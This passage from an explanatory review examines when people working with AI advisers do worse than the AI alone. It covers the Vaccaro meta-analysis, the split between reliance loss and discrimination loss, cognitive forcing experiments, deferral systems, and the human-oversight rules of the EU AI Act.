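The estimated trust was 0.285, so people gave the AI's evidence a little more than a quarter of its rational weight. Double counting seems to have mattered little. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The data rule out that people ignored this overlap completely, but they don't show how well people allowed for it.

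The workers followed GPT-4o in about 70% of their disagreements with it, even though they were estimated to give its evidence only a quarter of the rational weight. That estimate is so low partly because it reflects missing information as well as distrust. Kong and colleagues asked each model the same question up to 50 times and used the share of right answers as its confidence. Workers had a single conversation with the chatbot and never saw that number. Someone who doesn't know that GPT-4o gets a certain question right 49 times out of 50 can't give its answer the weight it deserves, however much she trusts it.

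Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for settling disagreements, to estimate how much accuracy would improve if trust were better calibrated. The rule used the worker's stated confidence and the AI's measured accuracy on the question to choose the answer more likely to be right. With GPT-4o, it followed the AI in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. This closed most of the gap between the pair and GPT-4o alone, but the pair still didn't do better than the AI.

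With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read what the AI had written and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. If they are right, the workers had some ability to spot Llama's mistakes, and a policy of trusting it based on those two numbers alone would have made no use of that ability.

### The wrong amount of trust, or trust in the wrong cases

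A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone by following it too rarely or too often, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures these two problems separately. It compares the real person with an imaginary one who follows the AI in the same share of disagreements but chooses those disagreements as well as possible. The reliance loss is the gap between the best possible score and the imaginary person's score, and it comes from following the AI too rarely or too often. The discrimination loss is the gap between the imaginary person's score and the real person's, and it comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

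In the first 100-case example, the best possible score is 90, which requires following the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The person followed it in 17. Someone who followed it 17 times, but only when it was right, would score 87, so the reliance loss is three points. The person actually scored 77, so the discrimination loss is another ten.

This explains why advice about the overall level of trust may achieve so little. If the person dropped three of their 13 overrulings at random, to reach the ideal number of 20, they would gain less than one point on average. The other way to improve without using judgement is to follow the AI every time, which would gain three points but make the person redundant.

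The method also explains why the usual way of counting can suggest both too little and too much reliance on the AI. A pair that beats the person but not the AI seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers often find that most errors in such studies come from accepting wrong advice, so they report over-reliance. Guo and colleagues point out that both patterns can occur when people rely on the AI about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases.

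Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In the one by Bansal and colleagues on law school admission questions, people followed the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Almost all of the loss was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to distinguish cases where they should follow the AI from cases where they should not. Explanations that simply raised or lowered people's overall trust in the AI therefore could not have helped much, and Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that show where the AI is likely to fail.

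In the second experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing by consulting the human answers. Such a pair is bound to compare poorly with the AI, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can complement each other.

In the third study, people estimated whether defendants would be arrested again, and some gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Answering first brought their overall level of reliance closer to the ideal. But their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so answering first didn't help them recognise which advice was good.

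The apparent size of the discrimination loss depends on how well an ideal person could have done. In the 100-case example, a score of 90 is possible only if somebody could tell who was right in every disagreement, and the cases may contain nothing that reveals this. Guo and colleagues make a similar assumption in their main figures, where they treat the outcome of each case as something the ideal person could have worked out. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate of what was knowable. Still, part of what they call discrimination loss may be impossible for anyone to avoid.

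Kong and colleagues think their model explains both losses, with too little or too much trust leading to reliance loss and ignoring the overlap leading to discrimination loss. But ignoring the overlap can't fully explain discrimination loss, because they found so little overlap among the chatbot users. People who can't tell which of their own answers are wrong, like the workers who sorted photographs, would choose the wrong cases even if there were no overlap.

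### When everyone gets the same advice

The pair's advantage over the AI comes entirely from what the person knows and the AI doesn't, and advice can lead the person to give up some of those correct answers. In the first 100-case example, the person became more accurate overall, but the number of cases that the person got right and the AI got wrong fell from ten to five.

In experiments reported in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021), people who received an AI's advice became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike and they lost some of what the researchers call unique human knowledge. (The title refers to the Borg, *Star Trek* cyborgs who share one mind.)

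One person working with one AI may do better by relying on it, even at the expense of independent judgement. This becomes a problem when an organisation combines several people's judgements, because combining them helps only if people make different mistakes. If nine people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all nine copy an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person's accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the vote's accuracy falls to 80%.

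Real people don't copy everything, so the true effect will be smaller than in this extreme case. But when Fügener and colleagues simulated groups using their experimental data, groups whose members had received AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. They suggest giving different people different advice, which worked well for both individuals and groups in their tests. Shared AI advice could also make second opinions less useful. A second radiologist is there to catch what the first one missed, and she is less likely to do so if the same AI has pointed both of them to the same answer.

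## How often people with AI do worse than the better of the two

To find out how often a pair does worse than the AI alone, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported an original experiment measuring people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate the size of the differences. These papers contain 106 experiments. Many tested several versions of an AI or measured performance in several ways, which gave the researchers 370 comparisons (effect sizes) to analyse.

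Of the 315 comparisons where people made decisions and researchers measured accuracy, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone in 175 (55.6%) and better in 140 (44.4%).

### What an average of −0.23 means

That count gives a loss of one point the same weight as a loss of 20. To account for size, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference into standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. This also let them combine experiments that used different units, such as the percentage of correct answers and the error in a forecast.

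Across all 370 comparisons, people working with AI scored on average 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, that is a loss of 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval is −0.39 to −0.07, so the average loss on such a test could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.9 points. The same team's later *AutoAnalysis* found a shortfall of about a third of a standard deviation, which is within this interval.

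Compared with people alone, pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations higher, or 6.4 points on the same test. The 0.64 may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the −0.23 figure.

A sentence in the paper's discussion could give the impression that pairs did worse than people alone and also worse than the AI alone. The results show otherwise:

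| Comparisons | Number | Pair against the better of the two | Pair against people alone | Pair against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 | +0.30 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 | −0.53 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 | +2.20 |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 | +0.22 |
| Creating | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 | +1.07 |

(Where people were better alone, +0.46 and +0.40 describe the same comparison. They differ only because they come from different statistical models.)

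Results differed most by whether the person or the AI was better alone. Pairs scored about half a standard deviation below the better of the two when that was the AI, and nearly as far above when it was the person. A better AI leaves people fewer mistakes to correct, as the arithmetic in the previous section shows, but that may not fully explain the difference.

### Fake reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong. The experiment kept the design, the kind of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

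| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the review task, people working with the AI scored four points lower than the AI alone. On the bird task, they scored nine points higher than people alone and 17 points higher than the AI alone.

If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Both figures are about 14 or 15 points higher than the better party's accuracy, so a lack of room for improvement can't easily explain why the pairs succeeded only on the birds.

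Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This makes sense for the hotel reviews, where a coin toss would score 50%. People who score 55% are mostly guessing, and they can't tell which of their guesses are right. Someone who recognises a bird has a reason to keep her answer. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision, so the result depended on how well they judged when to trust themselves.

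### Deciding and creating

Pairs also did better when they created something, such as text or code, than when they chose an option or estimated a number. The gain of 0.19 for creating could be due to chance (p = 0.18), but the difference between creating and deciding is unlikely to be (p = 0.006).

Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In a decision task, the person and the AI usually both do the whole job, and then somebody has to choose between their answers.

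Another explanation is that people were better than the AI at the creative tasks. Pairs beat the AI alone by 1.07 standard deviations on these tasks but beat people alone by only 0.52, which suggests that people were ahead on average. On decisions, the AI was ahead. The difference between creative tasks and decisions may therefore partly reflect who was better alone. Language models have become much better at writing and coding since mid-2023, so the advantage for creative work may have shrunk.

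People with AI can also do worse than the better of the two on creative work. In one of the experiments, an AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.8 for people who wrote their own.

### Nobody knows in advance who is better

The −0.23 is based on comparing the pair with whichever party scored higher, which researchers know only once they have the results. This makes the comparison slightly unfair to the pair. Suppose people and an AI would each score 75% in the long run, but chance shifts each measured score by about three points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 76.7%. A pair that also scores 75% will then seem 1.7 points worse, although it is as good as either party. This bias disappears when one party is clearly better.

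Someone who had to choose people alone, the AI alone or pairs for all these tasks, without knowing who was better at each, would have done worst with people alone. Pairs did 0.30 standard deviations better than the AI alone on average, although the interval just includes zero (−0.03 to 0.62). To beat the pairs, someone would have had to pick the better of the person and the AI for each task.

This defence of pairs has limits. The average of 0.30 depends heavily on tasks where the AI was far worse than people, and few employers would have left those tasks to the AI. Employers can also often find out which is better by testing both on old cases. If the AI is clearly better, −0.54 is more relevant than −0.23.

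### What the average leaves out

The results vary so much that no single average describes them well. About 98% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the standard deviation of the underlying effects is about 1.1, so a gain of 0.8 or a loss of 1.3 is quite ordinary. The overall loss comes mainly from experiments published in 2020 and 2021, when the average effects were −0.56 and −0.47. The average rose to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may have begun to design experiments with synergy in mind.

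One of the paper's referees argued, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that hospitals and courts keep people involved to catch rare, serious mistakes, not to raise average accuracy. In an invented example, an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and five of them are disasters. A person working with it makes 60 mistakes, but only one is a disaster. If a disaster is as bad as 100 ordinary mistakes, the AI's mistakes are equivalent to 545 ordinary ones and the pair's to 159. The pair counts as a failure on accuracy, even though most people would prefer it.

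Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and added a passage recommending that errors be weighted by their severity. But many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, so the meta-analysis can't show whether people prevent disasters.

The draft called the gain over people alone "weak synergy", but another referee doubted that name. If a strong AI is mostly improving the results of weak people, the referee wrote, the same is true of Google and Photoshop. The researchers renamed the gain "augmentation". The results partly support the referee, since the gain was 0.74 where the AI alone was better and 0.40 where people alone were better. But people still gained from an AI that was worse than they were, which requires some judgement about when to use it.

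### Little context and little feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers to see what participants had a chance to learn. All 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online experiments, where the person often sees only the same photograph or text as the AI. At work, people may know things that nobody has entered into the system. The meta-analysis could therefore understate what people contribute, although most of the bail judges described earlier had extra facts and still did worse than the algorithm.

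The typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers as they went along, or how well they were doing. These ten provided 98 of the 370 comparisons.

| | Average effect without feedback | Average effect with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 | +0.12 |
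| AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

For all comparisons together, Berger and colleagues put the probability that synergy was higher with feedback at 84%, which they call tentative. For AI that explained its answers, the probability was 97%. Their interpretation is that explanations help once people can check them against results and learn which ones to believe. (They count 172 comparisons with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues' own table has 142.)

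The main weakness is that none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the ten studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. At least a third of the comparisons with feedback come from Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately used an AI about as accurate as their participants, which makes synergy more likely with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics recorded in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. That is reassuring, but one of those characteristics, whether the AI was better alone, doesn't distinguish a narrow lead from a very large one.

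In three datasets that recorded each participant's answers in order, people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had useful signals to learn from. The trivia teams, who could hear which AI players were doing well, learned in much the same way.

### Reviewing default judgments

When someone is sued and never responds, a court can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the other side without a trial. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check whether the claim is valid. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant could help them.

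The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, now an older model, with links to the quotes and tables that supported each recommendation. Three trained research assistants determined the correct answers by majority vote. The analysis covers 408 case reviews, 204 with AI and 204 without, which is about half of the 792 that 66 students would have produced by reviewing 12 cases each.

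| Requirement | Defective (of 204) | Students alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date is proven and recent enough | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address is proven | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Balance owed is proven | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Every past owner of the debt is listed | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% |
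| Debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| A sworn declaration is included | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |

The AI alone did better than the students alone on all seven requirements. The students with AI did better than the AI alone on six of them, even though pairs usually do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the person. They were also 26% faster than the students without AI.

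Assisted students scored 5.3 points higher on average than unaided students (p = 0.0001). They scored only about one point higher on average than the AI, and Worledge and colleagues say they have not shown that difference to be statistically significant. Assisted students still followed some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. The links probably helped, because checking a quoted date is much quicker than finding it in 55 pages.

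Accuracy is an odd measure here, for the reason the referee gave. Only 89 of the 1,428 requirements in the table were defective, so someone who approved everything would have scored 93.8%, about the same as the students with AI, but would never have stopped an invalid claim.

The number of flawed cases that students caught is therefore more informative. Unaided students rejected eight of the 11 cases with a defect serious enough to prevent judgment, and students with AI rejected nine. Of the 18 cases in which the amount should have been reduced, unaided students caught 11 and students with AI caught 17. These figures don't show whether students with AI caught more than the AI would have alone. The court had granted judgment in all 188 cases that the researchers audited, including about 4% that it should have refused outright.

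Other recent experiments had mixed results. The trivia teams scored higher than a perfect choice between their two AI players would have. At least one human or AI player had the right answer at the start on 81.2% of questions, and the teams finished with 81.7% correct, so discussion must sometimes have produced a right answer that nobody had offered. But the problem persists with newer models. The used-car assessors did worse than GPT-5.1 alone, and the people who consulted GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone.

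### Which error is more common

A person working with an AI can do worse than the better of the two by relying on the AI too much or too little, and researchers disagree about which happens more often. The meta-analysis can't show which is more common because it records only final scores.

Gor and colleagues report that under-reliance was more common among the trivia teams, at 3.9% compared with 1.7% for over-reliance. The two percentages have different denominators. The first is the share of opportunities missed when the humans were wrong and an AI was right, and the second is the share of the humans' right answers that they gave up for a wrong one. Per 1,000 questions, there were roughly 15 cases of under-reliance and 7 of over-reliance, so under-reliance was still more common.

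In another part of the same tournament, teams instead tended to over-rely on AI. When deciding whether to mute an AI player, they usually acted too late.

Studies that describe over-reliance as the main problem often count how many wrong recommendations people accept, not how often people with AI do worse than the better of the two. Many of them also make the AI wrong unusually often, which alone can change which error is more common. Suppose that on two-option questions, a person who disagrees with an AI accepts 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right in 20 of 30 disagreements, she rejects six right answers and accepts five wrong ones. If researchers pick cases so that the AI is right in only ten of the 30, she rejects three right answers and accepts ten wrong ones. Her behaviour is the same, but under-reliance is slightly more common in the first set of cases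 and over-reliance is far more common in the second.

In six of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians rejected correct advice more often than they abandoned a correct answer to follow wrong advice. In the knee study, for example, they rejected correct advice 238 times and abandoned a correct answer 21 times. The exception was the study of colorectal lesions, in which they rejected correct advice 251 times and abandoned a correct answer 540 times. The clinicians in that study were more accurate than the AI, so they had more correct answers to abandon.

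Whether people keep a wrong answer or give up a right one also depends on whether an AI agrees with them. When a trivia team had a wrong answer and one of its two AI players agreed with it while the other had the right answer, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. When both AI players agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had started with the right one gave it up in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall.

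## What reduces the losses

A remedy can make people more sceptical of an AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In the first 100-case example, the person followed the AI in 12 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, and in five of the ten where only the person was right. Suppose a warning on the screen halves both numbers:

| | Right advice followed (of 20) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Score |
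|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 12 | 5 | 77 |
| Warning that halves all reliance | 6 | 2.5 | 73.5 |
| Same amount of reliance, better chosen | 15 | 2 | 83 |

The warning cuts over-reliance from 50% to 25% but raises under-reliance from 40% to 70%. The score falls by 3.5 points because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. If it had been wrong in most of them, the same warning would have raised the score. A study that measured only over-reliance would report the warning as a success in either case.

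The person in the last row follows the AI as often as before but is better at choosing when to follow it, and does better than the AI's 80. A remedy improves discrimination if it makes people follow wrong advice less often without a similar drop in how often they follow right advice. Payment and feedback together did this for Shaw and Nave's chatbot users, but most other remedies have worked less well.

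### Making people think first

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether these measures also stop people from accepting an AI's suggestions too quickly.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it suggested removing an ingredient with few carbohydrates instead of the main source.

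Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a note when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs made people answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Participants answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
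| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003) but barely changed overall accuracy. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong. That alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but it rose by only one. People in the forcing groups must therefore have done worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that they got about 67% of those questions right, compared with 72% for people using the ordinary designs.

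This rough calculation suggests that forcing helped people tell right advice from wrong slightly better, since it reduced reliance on wrong advice more than on right advice. Most of the benefit disappeared because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Someone who copied the AI every time would have removed the right ingredient in 75% of the questions.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

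Participants also rated the designs from 1 to 5. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). They trusted these designs slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), though both differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence of a drawback is that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

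The effort a system demands could determine whether anyone uses it. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher Riva predicts that people doing routine tasks will abandon demanding systems. Doctors and lawyers may be more willing to accept them.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait called need for cognition. But when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who removed the right ingredient by fairly similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among those high in this trait and from 9% to 26% among the others. The groups differed more in how often they got both the removal and the replacement right, which rose from 2% to 11% among those high in the trait and from 3% to 6% among the others.

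### Later tests of forced reflection

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, everyone answered first, so the experiment tested what further measures add to that kind of forcing. The researchers recruited 400 people to answer two law school admission questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. They then showed participants advice written by GPT-4o, now an old model, in one of four forms. On the law school questions, these were the results when the advice differed from a person's first answer:

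| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| An argument that never states the answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting mostly made people follow less of both kinds of advice. The reminder, the simplest measure, was the only one that significantly improved the ratio between the two columns (p = 0.04). That result comes from only two questions, and the reminder did not have the same effect on the bean estimates. None of the measures significantly changed people's final accuracy on either task. Bo, Wan and Anderson expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes.

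In the jar task, some people saw the AI's calculation without its final step. The share who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when it was good and from 85% to 57% when it was bad. People also spent much longer on the advice, so the extra effort mostly replaced the error of following bad advice with the error of ignoring good advice.

Some other studies report less over-reliance, but relying on AI too little matters too. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found less over-reliance when people finding shortest paths or correcting spelling and grammar saw only part of an AI's explanation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions about an AI's plan for a writing task with 214 people. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most,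 without increasing mental effort. People thought imagining a change to one step of the plan was more helpful. Combining the two exercises may have done harm.

According to *First Impressions* (2026), Li and colleagues found that explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made people's predictions of diabetes more accurate.

However, *Who Does What?* mentions studies in which forcing may have made automation bias worse, and notes that doctors can tire of alerts.

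Extra thinking time may also lead people to reject more advice, both wrong and right. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision did both. This is a correlation, so harder questions could explain some of it, but it matches the bean-jar results.

### Letting software choose who decides

With forced reflection, the person still has to work out when the AI is wrong. Software that learns to defer takes over that job. Inversion with a fixed threshold is a crude version, because it hands over every case on which the AI's confidence is low, even if people are bad at that kind of case. A trained system estimates how well people would do too:

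1. Researchers collect cases with known correct answers and record what people answered on them without help.
2. The software learns from these records to estimate, for any new case, the AI's chance of being right and a person's chance of being right.
3. It passes the case to a person if

   P(person right) − cost of the person's time > P(AI right)

   where the cost is in the same units as the probabilities.
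4. Researchers check the result on cases that the software has not seen.

In some versions, the AI learns how to answer and when to defer to a person in the same training. Training penalises it for its own mistakes on cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on cases it passes on. It can then concentrate on cases that people find hard, because improving on the ones they will answer barely reduces its penalty.

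Suppose an AI is 65% sure about each of two forum messages. One is ironic, and moderators get 90% of such messages right. The other is full of slang that few moderators know, and they get only 50% of such messages right. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.717 would send both to a moderator, for an expected 1.40 right answers out of two. A trained system that ignored the cost of the moderator's time would send only the ironic one and leave the other to the AI, for an expected 1.55.

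The drawback is that the system needs data on human errors. If moderators are right about 80% of the time on one kind of message, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 checked answers. Measuring it separately for each moderator takes many times more.

Often nobody knows the correct answers. When a judge jails a defendant, for example, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Once the system is running, people also stop answering the cases the AI handles, so the data on how well people would do on those cases gradually goes out of date.

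Since the person never sees the AI's advice, the result depends on how well the software distinguishes between cases. In the photograph experiment, inversion with a fixed threshold scored ten points higher than the AI alone. That figure was calculated from answers people gave in an online experiment, so it isn't evidence of how a trained system performs at work. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that even a well-trained system can't make the ideal choice if people know things it can't observe.

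### Showing advice only where it should help

Another option is to let the person decide every case but hide the AI's advice when it is likely to do harm. In the 100-case example, suppose the AI is confident about half of the cases and doubtful about the rest. If the person still follows 60% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice in the disagreements, showing the advice has these effects:

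| | Only the AI right | Only the person right | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 confident cases | 15 | 1 | +8.5 |
| 50 doubtful cases | 5 | 9 | −1.5 |

Showing all the advice gives a score of 77, as before, and showing it only in the confident cases gives 78.5. The person is no better at judging advice but receives less harmful advice. The pair still scores below the AI's 80.

In the chest X-ray study, radiologists became less accurate when they saw the AI's uncertain probabilities. Hiding those probabilities might have helped, but the researchers did not test that.

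The benefit seems smaller for the beer reviews, where using the AI's advice only when it was most confident would have given about the same score as seeing all of it with confidence scores. Both examples reuse laboratory data, so neither measures the effect of selective display in a hospital or an office.

Hiding advice also creates a risk. If a hospital's software normally marks suspicious areas, a doctor may assume an unmarked scan is healthy when the software was only unsure. That would be an error of omission. To prevent it, the screen would need to show "nothing found" and "no advice" differently.

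A milder version is for the AI to give information without a recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only described the situation in a flag, their decisions stayed unbiased. This helps when the AI is biased, but people might also benefit less from correct advice if it is easier to disregard.

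Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which would also limit the annoyance. This requires predicting when a particular person will go wrong. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats need for cognition as one trait these predictions should take into account.

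### Teaching people where the AI fails

Telling people that an AI is bad at irony might help them find its mistakes, but telling them only that it is wrong 20% of the time doesn't. Suppose that in the 100-case example, irony is involved in eight of the ten cases where only the person is right, but in only four of the 20 where only the AI is right. A person who overrules the AI on irony and follows it in the other disagreements gets 84 cases right, more than the AI alone. This works because the AI's mistakes cluster in messages that people can recognise, and that they understand better than the AI does.

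The closest measured effect comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who found a gain of 7.2 points when people could look up both where the AI was accurate and facts about the task. Participants had this information on screen during a single online session, so the result doesn't show whether employees would remember such a lesson months later. A new version of the AI may also fail on different cases.

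General training about bias is less useful. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes on written cases. But it also cites a study in which teaching medical students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors. Neither study tested AI advice. *Advice from artificial intelligence* mentions a training exercise that reduced people's biases and led them to take more advice, which is an improvement only if enough of the extra advice is right.

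### The human oversight rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, and override its output. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing who can get a loan.

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those two. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment now in force has moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI covered by Annex I, which deals with products such as medical devices, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter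 III of the Act, which contain Article 14.

People can be aware of automation bias without knowing which recommendations are wrong. An overseer who heeds the warning may just accept less advice, like the person in the second row of this section's first table. The warning in Article 14 also covers only relying on AI too much, although the bail judges and most of the clinicians in the seven diagnostic studies rejected a lot of good advice. The requirement to understand the system's limits is more promising, because it could lead employers to teach overseers where the AI fails.

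### Green's objection

Ben Green criticises oversight rules more fundamentally in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Governments want to use algorithms that may be inaccurate, biased or inflexible, and they reassure the public by promising that a person will check the results. This protects the public only if the reviewer can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that reviewers often cannot.

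If he is right, such a rule can be worse than having no rule. The presence of a human overseer creates a false sense of security, so an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that the public would otherwise have rejected. The agency can also avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

The bail study supports Green's doubts that people can correct algorithms, since most of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion. But a few did better, and the students who reviewed default judgments caught most of their AI's mistakes. How well people correct an AI therefore depends on who they are and how easily they can check its work. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency could test how well its staff catch mistakes by giving them old cases with known answers and including some deliberately wrong recommendations.

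### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Someone could accept that human oversight lowers average accuracy and still support it because people prevent rare disasters. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI made 50 mistakes, five of them disasters, while the pair made 60 mistakes, one of them a disaster. The pair is the better choice if a disaster is more than 3.5 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, a condition easily met in medicine or criminal justice.

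This reply works only if the person catches the disasters, and Green doubts that people have that kind of ability. Rare mistakes may be especially easy to miss because people see so few of them. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also took less care when their AI was more accurate. An employer who relies on this argument should test how many serious mistakes its staff catch, since their overall accuracy won't show this.

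Another reason to involve a person is that anyone who is refused a loan or loses a court case should be able to present facts the software lacks to somebody who can change the decision. This can justify some loss of accuracy, because people may value a fair hearing for its own sake. But a person doesn't have to decide every case, since the chance to appeal to one could be enough. Appeals also protect only those who use them, and most people sued over debts in Los Angeles never respond.

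Accountability is a stronger reason for a person to make the original decision. A judge can explain a ruling and take responsibility for it, and in some places voters can remove her. This accountability is valuable even if she is no more accurate than the algorithm.

Accountability depends on the judge having enough time and authority to decide differently. Court staff with four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements can sign a decision, but blaming them for its mistakes would mostly protect whoever designed the process. Even when judges have real authority, their discretion can make outcomes worse. In the bail study, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 15%, so anyone who defends their discretion on grounds of accountability has to argue that accountability justifies that increase.
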